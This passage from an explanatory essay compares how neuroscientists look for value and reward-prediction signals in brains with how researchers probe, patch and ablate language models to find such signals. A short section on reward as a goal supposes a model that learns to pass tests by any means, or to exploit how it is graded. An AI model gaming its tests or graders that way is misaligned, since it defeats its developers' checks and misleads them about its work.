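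Cosine similarity measures this agreement. It is 1 for directions that match, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Makelov and colleagues made the comparison in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, for a direction that carried information about the order of two names. They found a similarity of 0.78, compared with roughly 0.03 for random directions.

Another test holds the rest of the network still. In brains, attention is a rival explanation for value signals that is hard to rule out. Language models have a mechanism called attention, which controls how much information each token takes from earlier ones. A researcher could change a candidate value signal while freezing these attention patterns at their normal settings. If the choice still shifted, the signal would not be working by redirecting the model's attention. (The mechanism shares a name with attention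 in animals, but the two may have little else in common.)

Researchers can copy a network and train each copy differently. For example, they could take a model that favours coding tasks, then reward one copy for choosing them and another for avoiding them. Both copies would keep much the same knowledge of what people generally like, so a signal that came to differ between them would be more likely to reflect the model's own choices than that knowledge. Some developers also publish checkpoints, versions saved during training, which let researchers find out when a signal first appeared.

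### A network version of the additivity test

Hayden and Niv proposed an additivity test for brains, in which experimenters check whether two small offers of juice produce the same activity as one large offer. A version for a language model could replace the juice with hours of volunteer help that the model can choose to provide for a food bank.

The experimenter would begin by fitting values to the model's choices. The model sees pairs of offers, and the experimenter reads the probability of each answer directly from the output, without having to collect thousands of separate replies. A standard choice curve turns these probabilities into a value $u$ for each offer:

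$$P(\text{choose } i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

Only differences between values matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every value would fit the choices equally well. Sums of values would be meaningless without a fixed zero point, so the experimenter includes the offer "no change" and sets its value to 0.

Next, the experimenter trains a linear probe on single offers of many kinds to read these values from the activations, then applies it unchanged to two-part offers. Suppose that 2, 5, 8 and 10 hours have values of 1, 2, 2.7 and 3, and that the model is indifferent between 10 hours in one block and 10 hours in two. The table shows the expected readings if the probe measures the value of the whole offer, and if it measures something simpler.

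| Offer | Worth of the whole offer | Sum of the parts' readings | Average of the parts' readings | Last part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 hours, then 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 hours, then 8 | 3 | 3.7 | 1.85 | 2.7 |
| 8 hours, then 2 | 3 | 3.7 | 1.85 | 1 |

The sum is too high because each extra hour is worth less than the one before. If the model preferred one block to two, the right target would be the value of the split offer implied by its choices. As with brain readings for bundles of snacks, the experimenter should compare the readings directly, because a correlation doesn't reflect differences in scale.

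Language models can add, so "5 hours, then 5" and "10 hours" may produce the same reading just because the network has worked out the total. One control uses things that get worse in larger amounts, such as hours of power cuts at a hospital. As the hours increase, a signal for the amount would rise, while a signal for value would fall. Another control uses mixed offers. The experimenter finds out from the model's choices how many hours of help are worth as much as two hours plus a crate of tinned food, then checks whether the two offers produce the same reading, since adding up the hours could not explain that match.

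To control for a token's identity, the experimenter could invent two tokens, one blue and one red, and train two copies of the model. In one copy, choosing blue earns three times as much reward as choosing red, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Both copies then read the same text. A signal for colour should be the same in both copies, while a signal for worth should switch between the tokens. Kuwabara's group reversed the meaning of odours for two of their mice for a similar reason, but no two mice start with identical brains.

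The experimenter should also control for position and length. Each part of an offer should come first in half of the prompts, and each offer should appear equally often as option A and as option B. The probe should always read from the same place, such as the full stop after the offer. "5 hours, then 5" is more fairly compared with "10 hours, then 0" than with the shorter "10 hours". The experimenter can also add an irrelevant sentence to see whether the reading changes. Combinations should be new to the model, which is easiest to check when its training text is public.

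None of this would distinguish the model's own preferences from its knowledge of what other people prefer. To do that, the experimenter can ask the model which offer most people would choose, and focus on cases where its own choice differs.

The last step is to patch the signal. When an offer of 5 hours and then 5, worth 3, is set against a rival worth 2.5, the choice curve gives the split offer a 62% chance of being chosen. If the experimenter replaces the split offer's reading with the reading for a single block of 5 hours, worth 2, that chance should fall to 38%. It should stay at 62% if the experimenter instead patches in the reading for 10 hours or makes a change of the same size in a random direction.

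A model that passed all of these tests would have a quantity that combines the parts of an offer and affects its choices by the predicted amount. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might encode value along a curve or store the value of combinations somewhere the probe didn't cover.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a fully accessible and fully understood system, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

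"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested a simulated chip that ran three video games by removing its transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. Those 385 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needed and another did not, but a researcher who did not know how the chip worked might conclude that some of them were *Donkey Kong* transistors.

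Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the examples had a direct role in setting brightness. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors recovered real parts of the design, including the clock signal that keeps the chip in step, but it did not show how the chip reads an instruction and carries it out.

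The study is a fair warning about analyzing data without a hypothesis, but it applies less to a well-designed experiment. The simulations covered only the start-up of each game, and Jonas and Kording say that the removals would have been more informative with a task that isolated one operation. They also say that the right hypothesis about a system's structure would be fairly easy to test. Researchers who look for value already have a hypothesis and tasks designed around it, but they usually lack a case where they know the answer. They could follow Jonas and Kording's advice to try methods on known systems first by building two small networks that make the same choices, one that computes a value for each option and one that stores the winner of every pair. A method that reported value in both would not be worth using on a language model.

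### Signals the network does not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on a network's output. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains a block that expands 768 numbers per token into 3,072 and then compresses them back to 768. Makelov and colleagues point out that this compression leaves at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three quarters, with no influence on the block's output. Activity in those dimensions can still vary with the text, and a probe would read it.

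The mouse recordings have a similar problem. Meshulam and colleagues could tell from activity in nearly every brain area whether a mouse had just received water. But mice lick when they get water, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the licking. Activity after a reward rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licks. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with mice that are no longer thirsty, which would lick the same way but value the water less.

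A common check on probes is to train the same probe on shuffled values, or on a network with random weights. This detects probes flexible enough to learn almost anything, but a probe can pass the check and still decode information that the network doesn't use. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses that information.

Interventions can mislead in their own way, which Makelov and colleagues illustrate with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden activity is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always zero.

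Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activity from a run where the input was 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden activity changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same output as an input of 5 would produce, so the direction appears to carry the input. But the third unit, which actually carries the input to the output, has not changed. Instead, the patch has used variation in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which plays no part in the network's normal operation.

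Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model completed sentences such as "When Ann and Bill went to the shop, Bill gave a drink to", where the right answer is Ann. The researchers looked for a direction along which patching would push the model towards Bill. They searched both the expanding block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to matter little for the task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The figures are the percentages by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, and a figure above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

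| What the researchers patched | Block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the block, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not influence the output. Patching the whole block even made the model slightly more confident of the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as they should if the network uses the direction. The researchers also found an effective direction in the block after replacing its weights with random numbers.

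A search for a direction that changes a model's preferences may therefore succeed even in a place the model doesn't use. The table suggests two checks, removing the disconnected part and patching the whole component. Electrical stimulation also forces cells into patterns that no offer would produce. This objection applies less to the low-current result in monkeys, because the experimenters predicted the shifts from the cells' normal activity.

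A related worry about strong steering is that layers may correct each other's output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbours' contributions averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. In one model, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%.

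Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as layers adding candidate features and later layers removing the unsuitable ones. They suggest that this removal helps explain why steering often works only at extreme strength. If they are right, a probe on one layer may detect a value that the next layer removes, and steering strong enough to persist through later layers may take the activity far outside its normal range. Researchers can guard against both problems by reading several layers and comparing the size of the steering change with the variation that real offers cause. The pattern was missing, however, from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

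### When other parts take over

Ablation can produce the opposite error, making an important part look useless. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They measured how much each layer added directly to the score of the model's answer. They then ablated the layer, replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured how far the score fell.

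For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost whatever they received from it. When the researchers knocked out the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that added 10 points could look as if it added only 3.

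Developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them, but nobody had done so with this model. Even so, if ablating a value signal barely changes the model's choices, a researcher can't conclude that the model doesn't use the signal, because other parts may be compensating for its loss. Brains present the same difficulty, since other regions can take over from a damaged one.

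With a network, a researcher can remove one part, hold the later layers at their normal activity, and measure what the removed part contributed directly. That measurement does not settle which part is responsible for an answer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether it is the layer that normally produces the answer or the layers that can compensate when that layer is removed, which depends on what "responsible" means.

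### More than one explanation can fit

Suppose a small network chooses between two flats, A and B, and has already scored each for rent and size. Its hidden activity is $(a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2)$, and it picks A if the output is positive:

$$y = a_1 + a_2 - b_1 - b_2$$

One can describe this as a comparison of values, in which the network adds up each flat's scores and subtracts one total from the other, $(a_1 + a_2) - (b_1 + b_2)$. One can equally say that it compares the flats on rent, then on size, and adds the differences, $(a_1 - b_1) + (a_2 - b_2)$. The second description contains no overall value for either flat. Patching cannot decide between the two, because swapping in both of flat A's scores from another run changes the output exactly as the first description predicts, and swapping in both rent scores changes it exactly as the second predicts.

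Neuroscientists disagree about whether people value whole options or compare them one attribute at a time, and the same question remains open for a neural network even when we have complete knowledge of it. A later layer that kept only each option's total value would settle the question, because nobody could recover the separate attribute comparisons from that layer. This is a reason to look for a point where the network still represents an option's total value but no longer its individual attributes.

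In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 subsets of the network that could do the whole task alone. Each subset had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might run them, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

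As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These are toy networks, and large models learn far more than four tasks, so the problem may be milder in them. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say someone would have to demonstrate it.

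More than one explanation may fit the same network. A researcher who wants only to predict and control a model may not need a unique one. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Doing without a unique explanation is reasonable for an engineer who wants to steer a model's preferences. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the model values anything, because one explanation that fits may attribute values to the model and another may not.

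The choice of how to translate activity into value makes the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that match a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. One assumption is that different inputs produce different patterns of activity. A sufficiently flexible translation can then recognise each pattern, work out what the algorithm would have done with that input, and label the pattern accordingly. In that case the translation does the computing, even though the match seems to show that the network does.

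Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on untrained language models with random weights, using the same kind of sentence with two names and a gift. With a flexible translation, the models responded to swaps of activity as the algorithm predicted 100% of the time.

If the translation can follow any curve, a researcher could find value even in an untrained network. Restricting it to straight lines prevents this, but the researcher could then miss a value code that is curved. There is good evidence that networks encode some things along curves, and the brain may encode value that way too. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks, but they found that the translation could become simpler as training went on. A researcher could therefore compare the simplest translation that works before and after training, and take a large drop in complexity as a sign that the network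 has learned something like the algorithm.

### What access cannot decide

Complete access to a network removes the practical problems that make the brain evidence hard to interpret. Researchers do not have to guess at the activity of unrecorded cells, average over noisy trials, or rely on a current that excites everything near an electrode. Access also makes the traps above easier to detect, but it does not define value.

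The remaining problem is the circular reasoning in the brain evidence, which Hayden and Niv call the neuroeconomic relativity problem. Among other things, they propose changing people's preference for an option without changing what it is worth. For instance, people come to favour things just because they have seen them often, and this should not affect a pure value signal. They report that activity in the brain areas associated with value does change when experimenters alter preferences in ways that should not affect economic value.

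Researchers could run the same test with complete precision on a network. They could train a copy to choose an option more often, keep the option's consequences unchanged, and measure how far the candidate signal moved. If it moved, one researcher might conclude that the signal encodes preference and not value, while another might say that the training had made the option worth more to the network. Further recordings would not settle the disagreement, because the two would already agree about every activation and weight.

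State value is easier to check because it is a prediction. Researchers can compare a signal for expected reward with the reward the agent later collects. They need to know what the reward is, but they do not have to assume that the agent's choices reveal what it likes.

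## The brain's inborn reward circuit and the external reward of language models

To check whether a signal predicts reward, a researcher has to know what counts as reward and where it enters the system. Evolution has fixed much of this in animals, and anatomists know which cells to record from. A language model's reward exists only in the training software and is normally absent once the model is in use.

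### What evolution supplies

A newborn mammal does not have to learn that milk is good or that pain is bad. Schultz explains that food and drink are rewards because they keep an animal alive long enough to reproduce. He also points out that no sense organ detects reward the way the eye detects light or the tongue detects sugar. The same water is rewarding to a thirsty animal but not to one that has just drunk its fill, so the brain needs circuits that combine signals from the senses with information about the state of the body.

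Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, places the inborn part of this system in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the mouse brainstem, for example, a circuit that detects birds apparently connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (Byrnes, 2021) suggests that the rest of the brain, as much as 96% of human brain volume, starts out useless and learns everything during the animal's life. In later essays, Byrnes calls the inborn part the Steering Subsystem because it supplies the rewards and reflexes that direct what the rest learns. The 96% figure is a working hypothesis, and in 2023 Byrnes added a warning that the 2021 essay contains important errors, mostly about anatomy.

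Inborn circuits can also let an animal learn to value things its ancestors never encountered. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes specialised neurons that trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, in a pathway that links flavours with nutrients. Genes need not specify every nourishing food if the body can recognise the nutrients and the brain can learn which flavours accompany them.

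Dopamine is the chemical messenger most closely tied to this kind of learning. Almost all the neurons that release it have their cell bodies in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, so researchers know where to record the brain's learning signal. The neurons' fibres run to the striatum, the frontal cortex and other areas.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

In the 1980s and 1990s, Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. Unexpected juice caused a burst of firing. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light came before the juice, the burst came at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing fell below its normal level when the juice was due.

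Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised this pattern as the prediction error from reinforcement learning, and a famous 1997 paper made the connection. Suppose that the juice is worth 1, and ignore discounting:

| Event | Reward now | Value now expected | Value expected before | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
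| Juice after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice after the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The theory does not match the recordings perfectly. Byrnes notes that the response to the light grows faster during training than the response to the juice shrinks, whereas under the simplest version of the theory the two would change at the same rate. Some dopamine cells also fire in response to unpleasant events.

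Dopamine affects motivation and immediate behavior as well as learning. Animals that lose the dopamine in their forebrain stop looking for food and eventually starve, although they still swallow food placed in their mouths. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* links short bursts of dopamine to an animal's immediate response to a cue.

### How the circuit does the subtraction

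In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked in mice for the cells that subtract the old expectation from the new one. They used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, instead of giving the mice food or water, which would have set off learning all over the brain. One odour usually came before the stimulation and another never did.

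Over days of training, the dopamine signal developed small versions of Schultz's effects. It rose at the first odour, responded less to expected stimulation, and dipped when expected stimulation did not come. The rise and the dip were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Meanwhile, D1 neurons, a class of striatal cells, came to respond more strongly to the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself, which is how a learned estimate of state value should behave.

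The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly, in mice that had learned nothing about odours or rewards. Dopamine cells fired a burst when steady stimulation began and went quiet when it ended. In between, their firing settled slightly below normal. The formula for the prediction error accounts for this last detail. If value stays at $V$ and no reward arrives, the error is

$$\delta = \gamma V - V = -(1-\gamma)V$$

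With $V = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that comes to −0.1, whereas a circuit that only measured change would return to zero. From the size of the drop, Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for about half as much as one now. One earlier study of mice found 0.56 and another about 0.9.

In a last experiment, which used real water, the researchers silenced the nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned which odour predicted the water. The dopamine response to the odour shrank, and the response to the expected water grew greatly, as if the mice had stopped expecting it. The response to unexpected water stayed the same.

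On this evidence, the mouse is born with the subtraction and learns the values that go into it. But in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw says nobody yet knows how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place. Kauê Costa, another outside researcher, says the case would be stronger if stimulating these cells changed what mice choose.

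### A rival account of dopamine

Some researchers do not accept that dopamine carries a prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a theory called the adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR. Under ANCCR, an animal learns by working out, after something important happens, what came before it, and dopamine marks which events are important enough to learn from. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay from the laboratory behind ANCCR, compares this to falling ill after eating at a new restaurant, thinking back to the meal and avoiding the restaurant afterwards.

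The animal turns what it has learned about the past into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reward after cue}) = P(\text{cue before reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

If a tone sounds 100 times and 10 rewards arrive, each after a tone, then the tone came before 100% of the rewards. The predicted chance of a reward after a tone is therefore $1 \times 10/100$, or 10%. This calculation doesn't need a running estimate of future reward. If ANCCR is right, the dopamine recordings are no longer evidence that the brain tracks state value.

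The theory's supporters point to dopamine that climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward. In the original prediction-error theory, such a ramp should disappear with practice, because an error late in the approach raises the value the animal assigns to earlier moments until no error is left. Theorists have modified the theory to allow ramps, but the essay objects that different experiments now require different versions. Researchers can also choose how a model divides an animal's experience into situations, which makes the theory hard to refute.

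The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* presents evidence against ANCCR. Its author's group put mice in a virtual corridor and suddenly moved them closer to a reward or further from it. Dopamine briefly rose or fell accordingly, as expected if it tracks changes in value, but ANCCR did not reproduce this pattern in the group's simulations. Dopamine also dips further when a missing reward was 90% likely than when it was 10% likely, and ANCCR needs extra assumptions to explain this difference.

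Qian, Burrell and colleagues compared the theories directly in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). Mice learned that odour A brought water 75% of the time. One group then got extra water without warning, and another got the same extra water after a new odour. In both groups, half of all rewards now came after odour A, so a mouse that only looked back from each reward to the odour before it would have found no difference. Yet only the mice that got water without warning licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell much further than the other group's.

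A prediction error can explain this because the dopamine response to an odour depends on what the mouse expected just before. If odour A is worth 0.75 and the mouse was expecting nothing, the jump in expected value is 0.75. If unannounced water has made waiting worth 0.3, the jump is only 0.45. The explanation works only with a suitable description of the waiting period, and one version that Qian and colleagues tried wrongly predicted a fall in both groups. ANCCR's supporters object to this flexibility in choosing a description. In the theory's favour, neural networks that the researchers trained on the task learned a suitable description without being given one. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, took the results as support for prediction errors.

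ANCCR's supporters have since produced results that are harder for the older theory to explain. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), mice learned that two tones were each followed by sugar water half the time. When the researchers simply stopped rewarding tone A, the mice stopped licking but relearned within a few trials once the rewards came back. When the researchers stopped rewarding tone A but kept rewarding tone B, the mice relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. Suppressing dopamine at the moment of reward prevented this memory loss. The mice relearned slowly even if the rewards for tone B came days after they had stopped responding to tone A. ANCCR predicts this because, in the theory, each reward without tone A weakens the memory that tone A comes before rewards.

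Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice with ten minutes between trials learned a tone's meaning in about 9 trials, while mice with one minute between them needed about 94, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. Researchers could add a rule to a prediction-error model so that learning is faster when rewards are rare, but the standard theory doesn't require such a rule.

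Most of this evidence comes from two laboratories, each of which supports its own theory. The best evidence about the circuit itself comes from stimulating D1 neurons, and it favours the prediction error. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, accepts that the experiment shows where the subtraction happens, but tells Mesa that it does not totally rule out his theory, which also involves a difference in value. The memory and timing experiments suggest that the standard theory is at least incomplete as an account of learning. Under either theory, the brain has an inborn teaching signal that comes from cells researchers can find.

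### Where reward enters a language model

Pretraining uses no reward. The developers take a text of $T$ tokens and adjust the model's weights, $\theta$, to reduce the average loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave that token a 25% chance, the loss is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. At 50%, the loss is about 0.69. This loss is also a prediction error, but it measures how wrong the model was about the next token, regardless of whether the text describes something good or bad. The loss on a sentence about a disaster is close to zero if the model gave each of its tokens a high probability.

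Developers introduce reward when they use reinforcement learning in post-training. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and something outside the model scores it. For mathematics or code, a program can check the result or run tests. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers often train a separate network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. A common method fits these choices with the same kind of curve that neuroeconomists fit to a monkey's choices between juices, using the scores of the two answers instead of the values of the juices.

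A reward model puts different kinds of things on a single scale of value. But the scale measures how much the people who compared the answers valued them, and the reward model is a separate network from the one users talk to.

The score then changes the weights of the language model. The basic policy-gradient update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

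where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer, $R$ is the answer's score and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The baseline $b$ is a typical score for that prompt, which some methods get from a critic and others from an average over several answers. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer more probable. If an answer scores 1 and the baseline is 0.6, the weights move 0.4 units in that direction. If it scores 0, they move 0.6 units the other way.

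The difference $R - b$ between the reward and the baseline resembles the dopamine signal, since it is positive when an answer does better than expected. In a mouse, the cells that compute this prediction error are part of the brain that learns from it. In this kind of training, software outside the model computes the difference and uses it to change the model. The model doesn't receive $R$ as input unless someone writes the score into its prompt.

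Pretraining follows the same rule, except that $R - b$ is always 1 and a token from a human author replaces the model's own answer. This makes whatever the author wrote more probable, without anyone judging the model's choices.

| | What drives learning | Where it comes from | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Reward and prediction error, throughout life | Circuits inside the brain | Connections between neurons, and current behaviour |
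| Model in pretraining | Error in predicting the next token | The training text | Weights |
| Model in reinforcement learning | Score for an answer | A program or a separate model | Weights |
| Model in use | Normally nothing | – | Only activations |

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Clicking a thumbs-up button may affect the training of a later version, but the click does not reach the model during the conversation. The model may respond to praise or a score that a user types, but only as it has learned to respond to text.

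A signal for expected reward is easier to check in a language model than in a mouse, because the developer has the exact program or network that produced the reward scores, while nobody can write down a mouse's reward function.

### What a policy learner has to remember

Reward can shape behaviour without leaving behind any record of what each option was worth. Hayden and Niv make this argument about the brain with the example of an animal that has four possible actions, which pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner makes actions more or less likely according to how well they turn out, and it may end up always choosing the third action. These are their illustrative figures for how strongly it leans towards each:

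| Action | Juice | Strength during learning | Strength at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 drop | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 drops | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 drops | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 drops | 0.2 | 0 |

The third and fourth actions yield the same reward, but the learner happened to get more practice with the third. By the end, nobody could tell from these strengths that the fourth action yields three times as much reward as the first. Adding a critic would not help, because a critic estimates the value of the whole situation, not of each action.

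Hayden and Niv also cite evidence that people learn this way. In a 2015 study by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they then had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to pick the losing option, which makes sense if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one" but not how much each was worth. People who stored values relative to the alternatives would make the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against a fixed common currency than against value in general.

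The argument applies naturally to language models because post-training so often uses policy gradients. But a policy does not always lose the information. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point, $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the four actions start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, their probabilities end up at about 5.4%, 15%, 40% and 40%. The two best actions stay tied, and anyone can calculate the differences between the rewards from these probabilities. For instance, the natural logarithm of 40/5.4 is about 2, which is the difference between 3 drops and 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used this relationship in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train language models on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

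Training may stop well short of the ideal, and some developers leave the penalty out. Even when the calculation works, an observer needs the probabilities from both the old model and the new one to do it. The resulting number summarises how training changed the model's behaviour, much as a utility function summarises choices, but the network itself does not have to compute it.

### Value during learning and value during decisions

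Sripada replies that policy learners do rely on value, but only while they learn. He distinguishes decision-phase value, which a system uses to make a choice, from learning-phase value, which it uses only to adjust its future behaviour. In a policy-gradient method, the total reward determines how far and in which direction the learner's policy changes. It also puts different rewards, such as food and safety, on one scale. Sripada concludes that this total is a common currency, even though the learner can act without using it.

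He adds that a finished policy still carries some information about value. The best policy in rock, paper, scissors is to play each move a third of the time. Someone who knows that this is the best policy knows that no other would win more on average, but not how much any move is worth. If a learner falls short of the best policy, its habits don't reliably show which action is best.

Sripada's reply works better for animals than for language models. An animal that uses value only for learning still has that value in its brain, where an electrode might find it. For a language model, the value used in learning is a number in the training software, outside the model. So even if his whole argument is right, a common currency could have helped to train the model without being found inside it.

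Suppose a model receives reward when its code passes a set of tests. It might learn to consider several repairs, estimate how likely each is to pass, which would be decision-phase value, and write the most promising one. Or it might learn to recognise common errors and write the usual repair for each, without estimating anything. If both approaches produce the same answers, they receive the same reward. The update favours whichever approach is easier for the network to strengthen, but we can't tell which one the model learned just from knowing that reward shaped it.

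The study of winning and losing options suggests a way to find out. A researcher could invent four meaningless tokens and train a model to choose between them in pairs. The tokens would earn 0.8 and 0.6 in one setting, and 0.4 and 0.2 in the other. If the baseline is the average score in each setting, the token worth 0.6 falls 0.1 below its baseline and the token worth 0.4 comes out 0.1 above. The researcher would then pair those two tokens for the first time. A model that had learned only which token to favour in each setting should tend to pick the one worth 0.4, while a model that had learned what the tokens earn should pick the one worth 0.6. Training a second copy of the model with the tokens' roles swapped would control for any initial bias toward particular tokens.

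### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a model trained with reward doesn't necessarily want reward. He points out that in policy-gradient training, reward is a number that changes the weights. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and these don't have to include any representation of reward.

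A model rewarded for passing tests might learn to aim for correct code, for passing the tests by any means, or for pleasing whoever reads the result. It might also have no real goal. If these all produce passing answers, the score can't distinguish between them. Researchers who look for value only as "expected training reward" could therefore miss it in a model that evaluates its options by some other standard.

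Turner's argument shows that training with reward doesn't automatically make a model want reward, but it doesn't rule this out. If a model has learned how its developers will grade it, it can use that information to score higher, and training would then strengthen its tendency to do so. A general concept of what will score well becomes more useful, relative to a separate habit for each test, as the tests become more varied. Researchers would have to examine a given model's activations and behaviour to find out whether it has formed such a concept, because they can't tell from the training formula.

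### Value signals can be learned

A language model's lack of an inborn reward circuit would rule out a value signal only if brains needed such a circuit to hold one. Much of what neuroscientists call value is learned. The D1 neurons in Campbell and colleagues' mice began to signal the odour's value only after training, although the wiring that turned their activity into a prediction error was there from the start. Monkeys also have to learn how much apple juice a picture on a screen is worth. If Byrnes is right, the orbitofrontal cortex is in the part of the brain that learns from scratch.

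Training may lead language models to learn something similar. Pretraining favours tracking whether things are going well for a character, because this helps predict the story. Reinforcement learning favours detecting that the current approach is failing and trying another, which helps a model finish long tasks. Developers don't need to build in a place for value for either ability to emerge. However, the first would be information about somebody else's fortunes, and researchers using a probe could easily mistake it for the model's own evaluation.

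In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks, smaller than language models, on many short reward tasks and then froze the weights. The networks still learned new tasks through changes in their activity alone, and some of that activity behaved like the value and prediction-error signals in animals. This shows that ordinary training can produce a second, internal learning process. But the networks received each reward as an input and were also trained to output an estimate of value. A language model in normal use receives no reward input and usually doesn't output a value estimate.

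The inborn circuit also gives neuroscientists a check that researchers studying language models lack. An experimenter can know that a mouse deprived of water needs it without first observing the mouse's choices, which eases the problem of circular reasoning. Language models have nothing comparable to thirst that gives an independent measure of what is good for them. The training score is the nearest substitute, but Turner's argument explains why the model may not value it. Researchers have nonetheless reported candidate "value neurons", a "value axis" and signals that resemble prediction errors when a model learns from its prompt, all without anatomy to guide the search.

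## Signals of expected success inside language models

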